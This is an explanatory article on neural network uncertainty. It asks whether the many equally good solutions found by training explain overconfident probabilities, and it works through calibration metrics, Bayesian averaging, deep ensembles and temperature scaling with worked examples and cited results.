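# Does the multiplicity of solutions in neural network training explain poor uncertainty estimates?

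## What multiplicity and calibration mean

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function's outputs match a set of examples. A network that sorts images into classes returns a probability for each class. These probabilities are often poorly calibrated, meaning that they don't match how often the network is right. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2017 network that, on a standard test of small photographs in 100 classes, gave its chosen class an average probability of 87% but was right 72% of the time. Newer networks are often better calibrated before any correction, as Gillis and Trappenberg note in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), but the problem remains.

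Training also involves chance. The weights start at random values and the examples arrive in random order, so two complete training runs of a network produce different functions. The function a run produces is its solution. Two solutions can match the training examples equally well, score the same on examples held back for testing, and still give different answers for a particular new image. Someone who trains once gets one solution and never sees the others. In *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, Wilson and Izmailov (2020) claimed that neglecting the other solutions is the fundamental reason for the inflated probabilities.

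### A model with two weights

Even a model with two weights and one training example can have many solutions. The prediction is $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and the example is the input (1, 1) with target 2. Any weights with $w_1 + w_2 = 2$ fit it exactly, including $(w_1, w_2) = (1, 1)$ and $(100, −98)$.

Gradient descent, the standard way to train, changes the weights in small steps that lower the loss, which measures how badly the model fits the data. The loss here is $(w_1 + w_2 - 2)^2$. Its slope is the same in both weights, so each step adds the same amount to $w_1$ as to $w_2$, and the difference between them never changes. Training that starts at (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), where the weights are still equal and sum to 2. Training that starts at (3, 0) ends at (2.5, −0.5), where they also sum to 2 but still differ by 3.

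Both solutions predict 2 at the training input. At the input (1, −1) one predicts 0 and the other 3.

The training example determined the sum of the weights, and the starting point determined the rest. The same holds for any linear model with more weights than examples. *Direction Matters* (2020) explains that gradient descent never moves the weights at right angles to the training inputs. *Stochastic Gradient/Mirror Descent* (2018) proves that, with small enough steps, it ends at the exact fit closest to its starting point.

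The gap between the two predictions is $1.5(x_1 - x_2)$ at any input. It is only 0.3 at (1.1, 0.9), close to the training example, and zero at (50, 50), far from it, where both solutions predict 100. Solutions disagree where the prediction depends on something the data left open, and distance from the data does not by itself make them disagree.

### Three things that go by one name

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, draw the same comparison with a system that has too few equations. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors with equally good held-out performance. Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019), in *Detecting Underspecification with Local Ensembles*, apply the word to single inputs, calling a prediction underspecified if many different predictions for that input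 are equally consistent with the training data and the kind of model. In the two-weight model, the prediction is underspecified at (1, −1) but not at (50, 50). Writers use "multiplicity" for at least three situations, and the 2020 claim has a different meaning in each.

**Redundant weights.** Different weights can compute the same function. For example, a model that predicts $abx$ from a single number $x$ gives $2x$ with either $a=1, b=2$ or $a=2, b=1$. Large networks have far more of these equivalent settings. Reordering the ten units of a hidden layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the output, and ten units have 3,628,800 orderings. Wilson and Izmailov point out that a second weight setting that gives a similar function adds almost nothing to an average over predictions.

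In **solution multiplicity**, the functions themselves differ but fit about equally well, as in the two-weight model. Statisticians call the set of such functions a Rashomon set, following a usage Leo Breiman introduced in 2001. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines it as all models whose test error lies within a tolerance of some satisfactory reference model. The analyst picks the tolerance, so the size of the set is meaningful only relative to that choice.

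The number of good solutions is also a poor guide to how much they disagree, which is what matters for uncertainty. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks on each of five datasets. One pool varied only the starting weights, another only the order of the examples, and another only dropout (the random switching-off of units during training). A baseline pool varied all three. Varying the starting weights often spread the accuracies more widely, so fewer networks fell within the tolerance, but those networks often disagreed on more inputs. Varying the order of examples or dropout tended to give larger sets whose members agreed.

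**Near-best alternatives.** A model can have a single best fit while nearby parameter values are almost as plausible. Suppose a coin lands heads 7 times in 10. The single best estimate of its chance of heads is 0.7, but a chance of 0.6 makes the same tosses about 81% as probable as 0.7 does, so treating 0.7 as certain would be overconfident.

Logistic regression, a linear model that outputs the probability of one of two classes, also has a single solution when the classes overlap. Its loss then has one minimum, so every run that trains to completion arrives at the same function. Bai and colleagues prove that this function is still overconfident, even when the data come from a logistic model and there are many more examples ($n$) than weights ($d$). In the limit where both numbers grow in proportion, the model's probabilities are too high at every level above one half, by an amount roughly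 proportional to $d/n$. This is partly because, with finite data, the fitted weights point in a slightly different direction from the true ones, so among inputs that receive a probability of 0.9, the true probabilities average less than 0.9. A penalty on large weights generally reduces this overconfidence.

Does this result count against the 2020 claim? That depends on how one reads it. Wilson and Izmailov want to replace the single solution with an average over all weight settings, each weighted by its probability given the data:

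$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

Here $D$ is the training data and $y$ is the label. The average includes both rival solutions and nearby ones that are almost as good. So a theorem showing that overconfidence can occur with a single minimum refutes the idea that overconfidence requires several equally good solutions, but not the broader idea that it comes from trusting one estimate too much.

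### Measuring whether probabilities are right

A classifier's last layer produces one number per class, a logit $z_k$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Confidence means the probability of the predicted class. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling all three logits gives 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The scale of the logits can therefore inflate confidence without changing which class is predicted.

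A model is perfectly calibrated, by the usual definition, if for every $p$, a fraction $p$ of the predictions it makes with confidence $p$ are correct (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*). For example, of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. Calibration is a property of groups of predictions, not of single predictions. A model is overconfident when its confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident when it is lower.

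To check calibration on finite data, one sorts predictions into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its share of correct predictions. A reliability diagram plots the second against the first. Perfect calibration puts every bin on the diagonal, and overconfident bins fall below it. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy with each bin weighted by its size:

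$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $B_m$ is the $m$-th bin and $n$ the number of predictions. An invented set of 100 predictions from a ten-class network, in three bins, shows the arithmetic.

| Confidence range | Predictions | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
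| 1/3 to 2/3 | 30 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 60 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.090 |

The ECE is the sum of the last column, 0.115. The gap between overall confidence (0.765) and overall accuracy (0.67) is smaller, at 0.095, because the lowest bin is underconfident and cancels part of the overconfidence elsewhere. ECE prevents cancellation between bins by taking the absolute gap in each one, but cancellation can still happen inside a wide bin. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that the result depends on how one chooses the bins, and cancellation within bins is one reason it does.

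A worse defect of ECE is that a useless classifier can have an ECE of zero. If two classes are equally common and a classifier gives each a probability of 0.5 whatever the input, it is right half the time at a confidence of 0.5, so its ECE is zero. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) and the Brier score, for which lower is better, distinguish this classifier from a more useful one. The NLL is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true label. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth (1 for the true class, 0 for the others), summed over classes and averaged over examples. The useless classifier has an NLL of 0.69 and a Brier score of 0.50. A classifier that always has a confidence of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time also has an ECE of zero, but its NLL is 0.33 and its Brier score is 0.18.

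Gillis and Trappenberg describe both as proper scoring rules, which reward calibration and informativeness together. Only the true probabilities minimize expected NLL. But because NLL combines the two qualities, a lower NLL from averaging several networks could mean that the average is better calibrated or just that it is right more often. Much of the evidence on multiplicity consists of NLL results, which have this ambiguity.

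### Two kinds of uncertainty

A classifier may assign a probability of 0.5 because the image is too blurred to identify or because the training data contained no similar images. *JUCAL* (2026) gives the standard distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty that would remain even if we knew the true probability of each label given the input. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of those probabilities, and it should shrink as data accumulate.

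Comparing solutions is one way to separate ambiguity in the image from uncertainty about which solution is right. Suppose two training runs each give an image a probability of 0.5 for cat and 0.5 for dog. The average is 0.5 for each class, and the uncertainty comes from the image's ambiguity. If instead one run gives cat 0.99 and the other gives dog 0.99, the average is the same, but the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the conflict between the runs. The usual measure of this conflict is the entropy of the averaged probabilities minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, and is highest when all classes are equally likely. In natural-logarithm units, the measure is 0 for the first pair of runs and about 0.64 for the second, out of a possible 0.69. It is always 0 for a single run, because there is no other prediction to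 compare.

The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. Gillis and Trappenberg call the split a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either kind depending on the model class and the features. More training data also does not always remove epistemic uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some non-aleatoric uncertainty remains after any amount of data collected in the usual way, yet disappears after one observation collected differently. In the two-weight model, a thousand more examples at multiples of (1, 1) would leave the prediction at (1, −1) just as uncertain, but one noiseless example at (1, −1) would determine it.

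### Three failures called poor uncertainty

People who call a network's uncertainty estimates poor may mean any of three failures, and fixing one may not fix the others.

On average, the network may be overconfident on familiar inputs, those drawn from the same source as its training data. The gap between 87% and 72% above is an example of this failure, which ECE measures.

A network may also be highly confident on unfamiliar inputs. Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish a shifted input, such as a blurred picture of a dog, from one outside the task altogether, such as a bird shown to a network that learned only cats and dogs. The bird's features fit neither class, but they will fit one less badly than the other, and softmax turns that difference into confidence, so the network will probably not assign 50% to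 each. Accuracy and calibration still make sense for the blurred dog, but no available answer is correct for the bird, so researchers instead test whether some uncertainty score separates birds from cats and dogs. Good calibration on familiar inputs guarantees neither good calibration on shifted ones nor a score that can make this separation.

Lastly, confidence may fail to rank inputs by how likely the network is to be wrong. Ranking matters when, for example, a hospital wants to pass the doubtful cases to a doctor. A network that has confidence 0.99 on cases it gets right 85% of the time, and 0.90 on cases it gets right 60% of the time, is badly overconfident, but it still ranks the two groups correctly. The classifier that always gives 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but cannot rank inputs, because it gives them all the same confidence.

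### What would count as evidence

If multiplicity explains overconfidence, different runs should disagree on the inputs where they err, and averaging their probabilities should bring confidence into line with accuracy. Neither is guaranteed. Suppose five runs on a two-class task each have confidence 0.95 on every one of 100 inputs, and each is right on 80 of them. If all five err on the same 20 inputs, their average is also 95% confident and 80% correct. If each run errs on a different 20, every input has four runs right and one wrong, so the average is correct on all 100 inputs with a confidence of only 0.77, which is severe underconfidence. The average is calibrated somewhere between these extremes, when the runs share some of their errors, and how much real networks' errors overlap has to be measured by experiment.

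There is some reason to expect models to disagree roughly where they make mistakes. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier work in which predictions varied most near decision boundaries, where a small change in the input flips the predicted class. Errors are also likely there. But inputs near a boundary already tend to receive moderate probabilities, and for multiplicity to explain poor uncertainty estimates, models would have to disagree on the confident mistakes.

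A lower ECE after averaging is weak evidence on its own, because averaging tends to reduce confidence regardless of what inflated it. The top probability of an average can never exceed the average of the top probabilities, and it is strictly lower whenever the runs do not share a top class. The evidence would be stronger if confidence fell mainly on the inputs that the runs get wrong.

Overconfidence in a model with only one solution would count against the claim that multiplicity explains poor uncertainty estimates. Logistic regression comes close to being such a case, depending on whether solutions that fit almost as well as the best one count as alternatives. Fixing overconfidence without using alternative solutions would also count against the claim. Temperature scaling, which divides a trained network's logits by one number fitted on held-out data, is a method of this kind. Its success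 would not settle the cause, because a correction fitted to known labels can remove an average excess of confidence from any source. Stronger evidence against the claim would be that averaging training runs does not improve calibration further once each run has been temperature scaled. That test works only where labelled examples resemble the inputs met in use, so the claim could fail it on familiar inputs and still hold on unfamiliar ones.

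## From Bayesian networks to deep ensembles, 1990 to 2019

Researchers averaged the outputs of several networks before overconfidence became a common complaint. In *Neural Network Ensembles*, Hansen and Salamon (1990) chose a network's design by testing it on held-out parts of the data, then combined similar networks to reduce the remaining error.

The argument for averaging to correct unreliable probabilities came from Bayesian statistics. In *The Evidence Framework Applied to Classification Networks*, MacKay (1992) argued that a classifier should average its outputs over the possible weight settings, counting each in proportion to its plausibility given the data.

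### The average and the single point

A Bayesian calculation begins with a prior $p(w)$, which gives every weight setting a probability before any data arrive. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood $p(D \mid w)$, the probability that the setting gives to the observed labels:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}$$

The result is the posterior, which weights the predictions in the integral that Wilson and Izmailov recommend. Statisticians call the whole procedure Bayesian model averaging.

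Ordinary training uses the same quantities but returns only one weight setting $\hat{w}$, at a peak of the likelihood or the posterior. Minimizing cross-entropy, the NLL used as a training loss, maximizes $p(D \mid w)$. Adding a penalty on squared weights maximizes $p(D \mid w)\,p(w)$ instead, where $p(w)$ is a Gaussian (bell-shaped) prior. In both cases, predictions come from $p(y \mid x, \hat{w})$, as though the posterior had put all its probability on $\hat{w}$.

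A made-up example with three hypotheses shows when the shortcut matters. Each hypothesis gives a probability that an image shows a cat rather than a dog.

| Hypothesis | Posterior probability | Cat, image A | Cat, image B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Weighted average | | 0.90 | 0.47 |

Keeping only the most probable hypothesis gives image B a 95% chance of being a cat. The weighted average over all three hypotheses is $0.4 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.20 + 0.3 \times 0.10 = 0.47$, which slightly favours dog. For image A, the shortcut makes no difference because the hypotheses agree.

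The probability of 0.47 for image B is right if one of the three hypotheses is true and the stated odds are correct. Those odds depend on the prior, so a bad prior gives bad odds. Gillis and Trappenberg describe the choice of prior over a network's weights as still under-examined.

### Approximations around one solution

Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a real network. The output depends on the weights through many nonlinear layers, so no formula gives the integral's value. Brute force is also infeasible, because trying every combination of ten values per weight takes 100 evaluations for two weights and $10^{1000}$ for a thousand.

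MacKay used the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a Gaussian. The network is trained to a peak $\hat{w}$ of the posterior, and the Gaussian's width in each direction is set by how sharply the posterior falls away from that peak. The Gaussian is narrow where the posterior falls steeply, because the data have fixed the weights in those directions, and wide where the posterior is nearly flat. The full matrix of curvatures has one entry for every pair of weights, or a trillion for a million weights, so modern versions simplify it or restrict it to the last layer.

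For two classes, the effect on confidence has a simple approximate form. Suppose the network's logit for the first class (relative to the second) is $a$, and the uncertainty in the weights gives that logit a variance $s^2$. The averaged probability is then roughly

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{a}{\sqrt{1 + \pi s^2/8}}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A logit of 3 with no variance gives a probability of 0.95. With a variance of 4 the average probability is 0.87, and with a variance of 25 it is 0.71. MacKay called this "moderation" of the most probable classifier's outputs and reported that it improved performance. It resembles temperature scaling with a different temperature for each input. In this approximation the average moves towards one half but never crosses it, so the predicted class stays the same, whereas averaging the three hypotheses above changed the predicted class for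 image B.

The posterior of a network has many peaks, which a single Gaussian cannot represent. Neal (1992), in *Bayesian Training of Backpropagation Networks by the Hybrid Monte Carlo Method*, sampled from the posterior instead. His algorithm treats the weights as the position of a ball that rolls over a landscape, where more probable settings are lower, and gets random pushes. Over a long enough run, the ball visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability, so averaging the predictions along the way can approximate the integral to any accuracy. In *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, his thesis, which became a book in 1996, Neal showed that this method beat simple random walks. He also got good results from large networks on small datasets, evidence that averaging can remove the need to shrink a network to suit its data. Sampling still takes a lot of computation, though,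 and a run of practical length may never leave the region where it started.

Two methods that needed less computation came into wide use in the 2010s. One was variational inference, which turns the integral into a training problem. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) introduced a version in which each weight has a mean and a spread, and training adjusts both to bring the resulting distribution as close as possible to the posterior. This doubles the number of quantities to learn. Predictions are made by drawing several sets of weights from the distribution and averaging their outputs. On handwritten digits, the method performed about as well as dropout.

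Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, interpret the use of dropout at prediction time as approximate Bayesian inference. Dropout switches off random units during training and is normally disabled afterwards. Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on, passes the same input through the network many times and averages the results. It can therefore be applied to networks already trained with dropout.

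All of these shortcuts usually describe only the area around one solution. The Laplace Gaussian is centered on a single peak by construction. A variational Gaussian usually covers only one peak too, because the standard measure of closeness heavily penalizes placing probability where the posterior has almost none, and a Gaussian wide enough to cover two peaks would also cover the bad settings between them. In Monte Carlo dropout, every thinned network uses weights from the same training run. Peaks that differ only in the order of their hidden units compute the same function, so ignoring them is harmless. But if the other peaks compute different functions, these methods leave out most of the disagreement that the integral should include.

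### Five networks and an average

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, went back to separate networks, and offered them as an alternative to Bayesian methods. The procedure is short:

1. Choose a training loss that is a proper scoring rule. For classifiers, cross-entropy already is one.
2. Give $M$ networks different random starting weights. The recommended default is five.
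3. Train each network independently on the whole training set, in its own random order.
4. Average the predicted probabilities with equal weight:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, w_m)$$

Each network can also train on inputs shifted by 1% of their range in the direction that raises the loss. This helped on handwritten digits. On photographed house numbers, it helped a single network slightly, but the benefit shrank as the ensemble grew.

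Older ensemble methods, especially for decision trees, usually gave each member different data. In bagging, each member trains on $n$ examples drawn with replacement from the original $n$. The chance that a given example never appears is $(1 - 1/n)^n$, about 37% for large $n$, so each member sees about 63% of the distinct examples.

Resampling the training data is useful when a model has one best fit, because refitting it to the same data gives the same model. Averaging five logistic regressions fitted to the same overlapping classes, for example, would do nothing. Neural networks have many local minima, so a new random seed already leads to a different function, for reasons that later work on the loss landscape examined. Bagging gives each network fewer distinct training examples to create variety that the seeds already provide, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that it made their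 results worse.

They tested the classifiers on MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). Adding networks to an ensemble improved both accuracy and the scores for predicted probabilities. On MNIST and SVHN, ensembles beat Monte Carlo dropout with the same number of passes. On ImageNet, the gains leveled off quickly as networks were added.

| Networks averaged | Error | NLL | Brier score |
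|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 | 0.294 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 | 0.280 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 | 0.275 |

Adding the second network accounted for more than half of the total fall in NLL, and an ensemble of five achieved 88% of it. The error also fell by more than three percentage points, so it is unclear from the table how much of the fall in NLL came from better calibration. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues did not measure ECE for their classifiers.

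They did measure calibration directly in a regression task, where networks predicted a number, the release year of a song. People often train several networks to predict only the number and treat the spread of the predictions as the uncertainty. With five networks, intervals that should have contained 80% of the true values contained 20%, and the networks' predictions were much closer to one another than to the true values. When each network also learned to output a variance for every input, the intervals came close to their stated coverage.

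Their results on Boston house prices separate the effect of using several networks from the effect of learning a variance. When the uncertainty estimate used only the spread of the predictions, the negative log-likelihood (NLL, where lower is better) was 17.28 with five networks and 10.61 with ten. One network with a learned variance had an NLL of 2.55, and averaging five such networks lowered it only to 2.41. Most of their other regression datasets showed the same pattern. One exception was a naval propulsion dataset, where predictions were almost exact and the approaches performed about equally well.

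These networks were small, and a regression network without a learned variance cannot represent noise in the targets, whereas a classifier's probabilities can. Still, the result is a reason for caution about the multiplicity explanation, because disagreement between runs cannot measure noise in the data or errors that all the runs share, and these made up most of the uncertainty here.

### Inputs from unknown classes

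Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tested the networks on classes absent from their training data. They showed letters to networks trained on digits, everyday objects to networks trained on house numbers, and other ImageNet pictures to networks trained only on dogs. They measured uncertainty as the entropy of the averaged probabilities, which should be high for such inputs.

Entropy on the unknown classes rose with the number of networks in the ensemble. For the letters, it rose much faster than it did for Monte Carlo dropout with more passes, which stayed almost certain about some of them. The paper reports these results as histograms, without a detection rate, so the size of the advantage is hard to state. Another test mixed digits with letters and kept only predictions above a confidence threshold. Dropout's accuracy was low even at high thresholds, while ensembles were much more reliable.

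The networks agreed most strongly on the letter I, which looks like the digit 1. Every run had learned the same rule for a vertical stroke, so comparing runs did not reveal the problem. The two-weight model likewise showed no disagreement at (50, 50), even though that point is far from the data.

### Calibration under corruption

By 2019 there were many methods for estimating uncertainty, but most comparisons used clean test data. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared methods on inputs that differed increasingly from the training data. They tested an ordinary single network, the same network with temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference and ensembles of ten networks. They also tested versions of dropout and variational inference applied only to the last layer.

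The main experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet. The test images went through 16 types of corruption, such as Gaussian blur, at five levels of intensity, which made 80 corrupted test sets for each dataset. The true labels stayed the same.

The methods had similar, low expected calibration error (ECE) on clean or lightly corrupted images. As the corruption grew, accuracy and calibration worsened for every method, but at different rates. The table gives the median and quartiles of ECE across the corrupted sets.

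| Method | CIFAR-10: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | ImageNet: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaled | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

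On the easier CIFAR-10 sets, a single temperature-scaled network was slightly better calibrated than ten averaged networks. At the upper quartile, the ensemble's ECE was 62% lower than that of an unscaled single network on CIFAR-10 and 68% lower on ImageNet, while temperature scaling reduced ECE by 38% and 21%. The temperature is fitted on clean images and stays fixed when the images change, whereas averaging lowers confidence whenever the networks begin to disagree.

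Dropout's median on CIFAR-10 was as good as the ensemble's, even though all its predictions came from one training run. Sampling around one solution was therefore enough to match the ensemble under typical corruption, and combining separate solutions clearly helped only in the harder cases. Even in those cases, the ensemble's ECE on CIFAR-10 was 0.110, which is far from calibrated. These comparisons also used a temperature-scaled single network but an unscaled ensemble, so later studies that controlled for temperature better measure the effect of averaging itself.

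An ensemble of ten has ten times as many weights as one network, so its advantage might come from size alone. Ovadia and colleagues tested this by doubling the number of filters (the pattern detectors in each layer) in the single network and the dropout network. The wider networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated under medium and heavy corruption. This test covers only part of the tenfold difference in size, but the result counts against the simplest version of that explanation. Most of the ensemble's benefit came with the first five networks, though adding more, up to 50, still helped.

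The ranking did not hold everywhere. On rotated and shifted MNIST digits, variational inference did best under heavy distortion, despite having the lowest accuracy on clean digits. Ovadia and colleagues could not get it to work well on ImageNet or on text. In a task of predicting clicks on advertisements, where they randomly replaced some of the input features, the median ECE was 0.097 for the single network, 0.100 for the ensemble and 0.085 for dropout. Temperature scaling did worse, at 0.113. The ensemble still had the best Brier score at most levels of replacement. Ovadia and colleagues found that the Brier ranking was largely explained by the score's calibration component, which measures calibration differently from ECE. The ensemble did better than the other methods on this component at most levels, although its ability to separate clicks from non-clicks declined fastest.

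Results were again mixed for wholly unfamiliar inputs. When networks trained on CIFAR-10 were tested on images of house numbers, temperature scaling gave higher entropy than any other method, including the ensemble. On text, only ensembles had consistently higher entropy for newsgroup posts on topics left out of training. The hardest test mixed DNA sequences from ten known groups of bacteria with sequences from 60 unknown groups. Ensembles did best, but fewer than 65% of their predictions with at least 0.9 confidence were correct. The networks in each ensemble must have shared most of these confident mistakes, because their average confidence in a class can reach 0.9 only if nearly all of them favour it.

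### Standing and cost in 2026

Deep ensembles have kept the reputation these two papers gave them. Gillis and Trappenberg call them the gold standard in their 2026 survey. They rate uncertainty estimates as strongest from methods that train several complete networks and so reach separate modes, which are low-loss regions whose networks compute distinct functions. This rating is a qualitative summary of many studies with different set-ups, so it gives little indication of how large the advantage is in any one use.

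An ensemble of five networks needs five times the computation of a single network, both for training and for each prediction, and five times the storage. The members don't interact, so they can train at the same time if there are enough machines. Monte Carlo dropout with five passes also needs five times the computation for each prediction, but it trains and stores only one network. Temperature scaling adds almost no computation or storage. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggested training one network to imitate the ensemble's average prediction when memory is limited.

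Gillis and Trappenberg also give some single-network methods their highest rating for detecting unfamiliar inputs. These methods measure how far an input lies from the training data, and they need one training run and one pass per prediction. At least for that task, good uncertainty estimates do not always require more than one solution.

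## Overconfidence traced to the training loss, from 2017

Guo and colleagues looked for causes of overconfidence within a single training run, whereas research on ensembles compares one network with several. They argue that training keeps raising a network's confidence even after the network classifies nearly all the training examples correctly. This explanation would hold even if every run produced the same function.

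In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on two-class tasks. Guo and colleagues later compared LeNet, a five-layer network designed in 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy, and its ECE was 4.9%. The ResNet was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.5%.

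They then varied the networks' depth, width, batch normalization and weight decay. Adding layers, or adding filters to each layer, raised ECE substantially even when it reduced errors. Batch normalization, which standardizes the values inside a network during training, made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated. Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, improved calibration. In the 110-layer ResNet, increasing the penalty kept improving calibration well past the strength that gave the best accuracy. The best ImageNet networks of 2015 used about a tenth of the weight decay of earlier ones.

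Guo and colleagues wrote that they could not claim causality, and the role of multiplicity is also unclear. Two things could explain why larger or less penalized networks are more overconfident: they can reach higher confidence, and they can fit the same data with a wider variety of functions.

After 250 passes through CIFAR-100, a tenfold cut in one network's learning rate (the size of the training steps) lowered both its test error and its test NLL. The NLL then rose for a while, even as the error kept falling, from 29% to 27%. Since the network was making fewer errors, its probabilities must have been getting worse. The data and the design stayed the same throughout, so the existence of other solutions does not explain why its probabilities got worse when they did.

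### Why the logits keep growing

The cause is easiest to see with two classes. Let the margin $m$ be the logit of the true class minus the logit of the other class, so that a positive margin means a correct prediction. The cross-entropy loss on the example is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. A margin of 2 gives a loss of 0.127, and a margin of 4 gives 0.018. If training multiplies all the logits by a factor $c$, the loss changes at the rate

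$$\frac{d}{dc}\log\left(1+e^{-cm}\right) = -\frac{m}{1+e^{cm}}$$

which is negative whenever $m$ is positive. Once every training example is on the right side, larger logits always lower the loss, and no finite scale brings it to zero. The argument carries over to more classes, because the loss then depends on the gaps between the true class's logit and each of the others, and scaling widens all of them. A network can do this by enlarging the weights of its last layer.

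Bai and colleagues cite earlier proofs that when logistic regression can separate the two classes perfectly, no best fit exists and gradient descent makes the weights grow forever. The predicted probabilities then approach 0 or 1, which is overconfident unless the labels are almost certain.

The same growth in the logits worsens calibration and NLL on test images. Suppose a two-class network has a logit difference of 2 on every test image and classifies 88% of them correctly. Its confidence is also 0.88, so it is calibrated. Doubling the logits raises its confidence to 0.98 but leaves its accuracy at 88%. Its NLL rises from 0.37 to 0.50, because the loss on each wrong answer rises from 2.13 to 4.02. This is a simplified version of what Guo and colleagues saw, since the error stays constant here but fell in their experiment.

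Weight decay limits the growth. In a model with a single weight $w$ and a margin of $w$ on every training example, it adds a penalty of $\lambda w^2$ to the average loss. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the best weight is about 2.8, which gives 94% confidence. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the best weight is about 4.7, which gives 99% confidence.

The labels also contribute to overconfidence. Standard image datasets give each image one label, so the loss never penalizes greater certainty on an image the network already gets right. If 100 people had labelled the same training image and 88 had said cat, the loss on that image would be lowest at a margin of about 2 and would rise at larger margins.

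Every run minimizes the same loss on the same labels, so training pushes every run to inflate its logits. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) reports that three ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds had an average ECE of 3.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Averaging the runs' predictions cannot remove the overconfidence on images where all the runs confidently agree. But equally overconfident runs may still make different mistakes, in which case averaging would reduce confidence where it is too high. Logit growth therefore explains why each network is overconfident, but not how overconfident an average of several would be.

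### Dividing by a temperature

If the only problem is that the logits are too large, dividing them all by one number should fix it. Guo and colleagues popularized this correction, called temperature scaling. They chose the divisor, the temperature $T$, that minimized NLL on held-out data. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence. In the doubled-logits example, $T = 2$ restores the calibrated network exactly. Finding the best value takes a fraction of a second. The table shows ECE before and after scaling for some of their networks.

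| Data | Network | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet | 3.0% | 0.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 110 layers | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet, 40 layers | 10.4% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet, 32 layers | 15.0% | 2.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| ImageNet | ResNet, 152 layers | 5.5% | 1.9% |
| ImageNet | DenseNet, 161 layers | 6.3% | 2.0% |
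| Bird species | ResNet, 50 layers | 9.2% | 1.9% |
| Film reviews, two classes | TreeLSTM | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Newsgroup posts | Deep averaging network | 8.0% | 4.1% |
| Reuters news | Deep averaging network | 0.9% | 0.9% |

The Wide ResNet, the network with 87% confidence and 72% accuracy, has an ECE of 15%. This equals the gap between its confidence and accuracy, as happens when a network is overconfident at every level of confidence. Scaling also reversed the ranking of old and new designs on CIFAR-100, leaving the deep ResNet better calibrated than LeNet. Scaling did not help on only one dataset, Reuters, where the network was already well calibrated.

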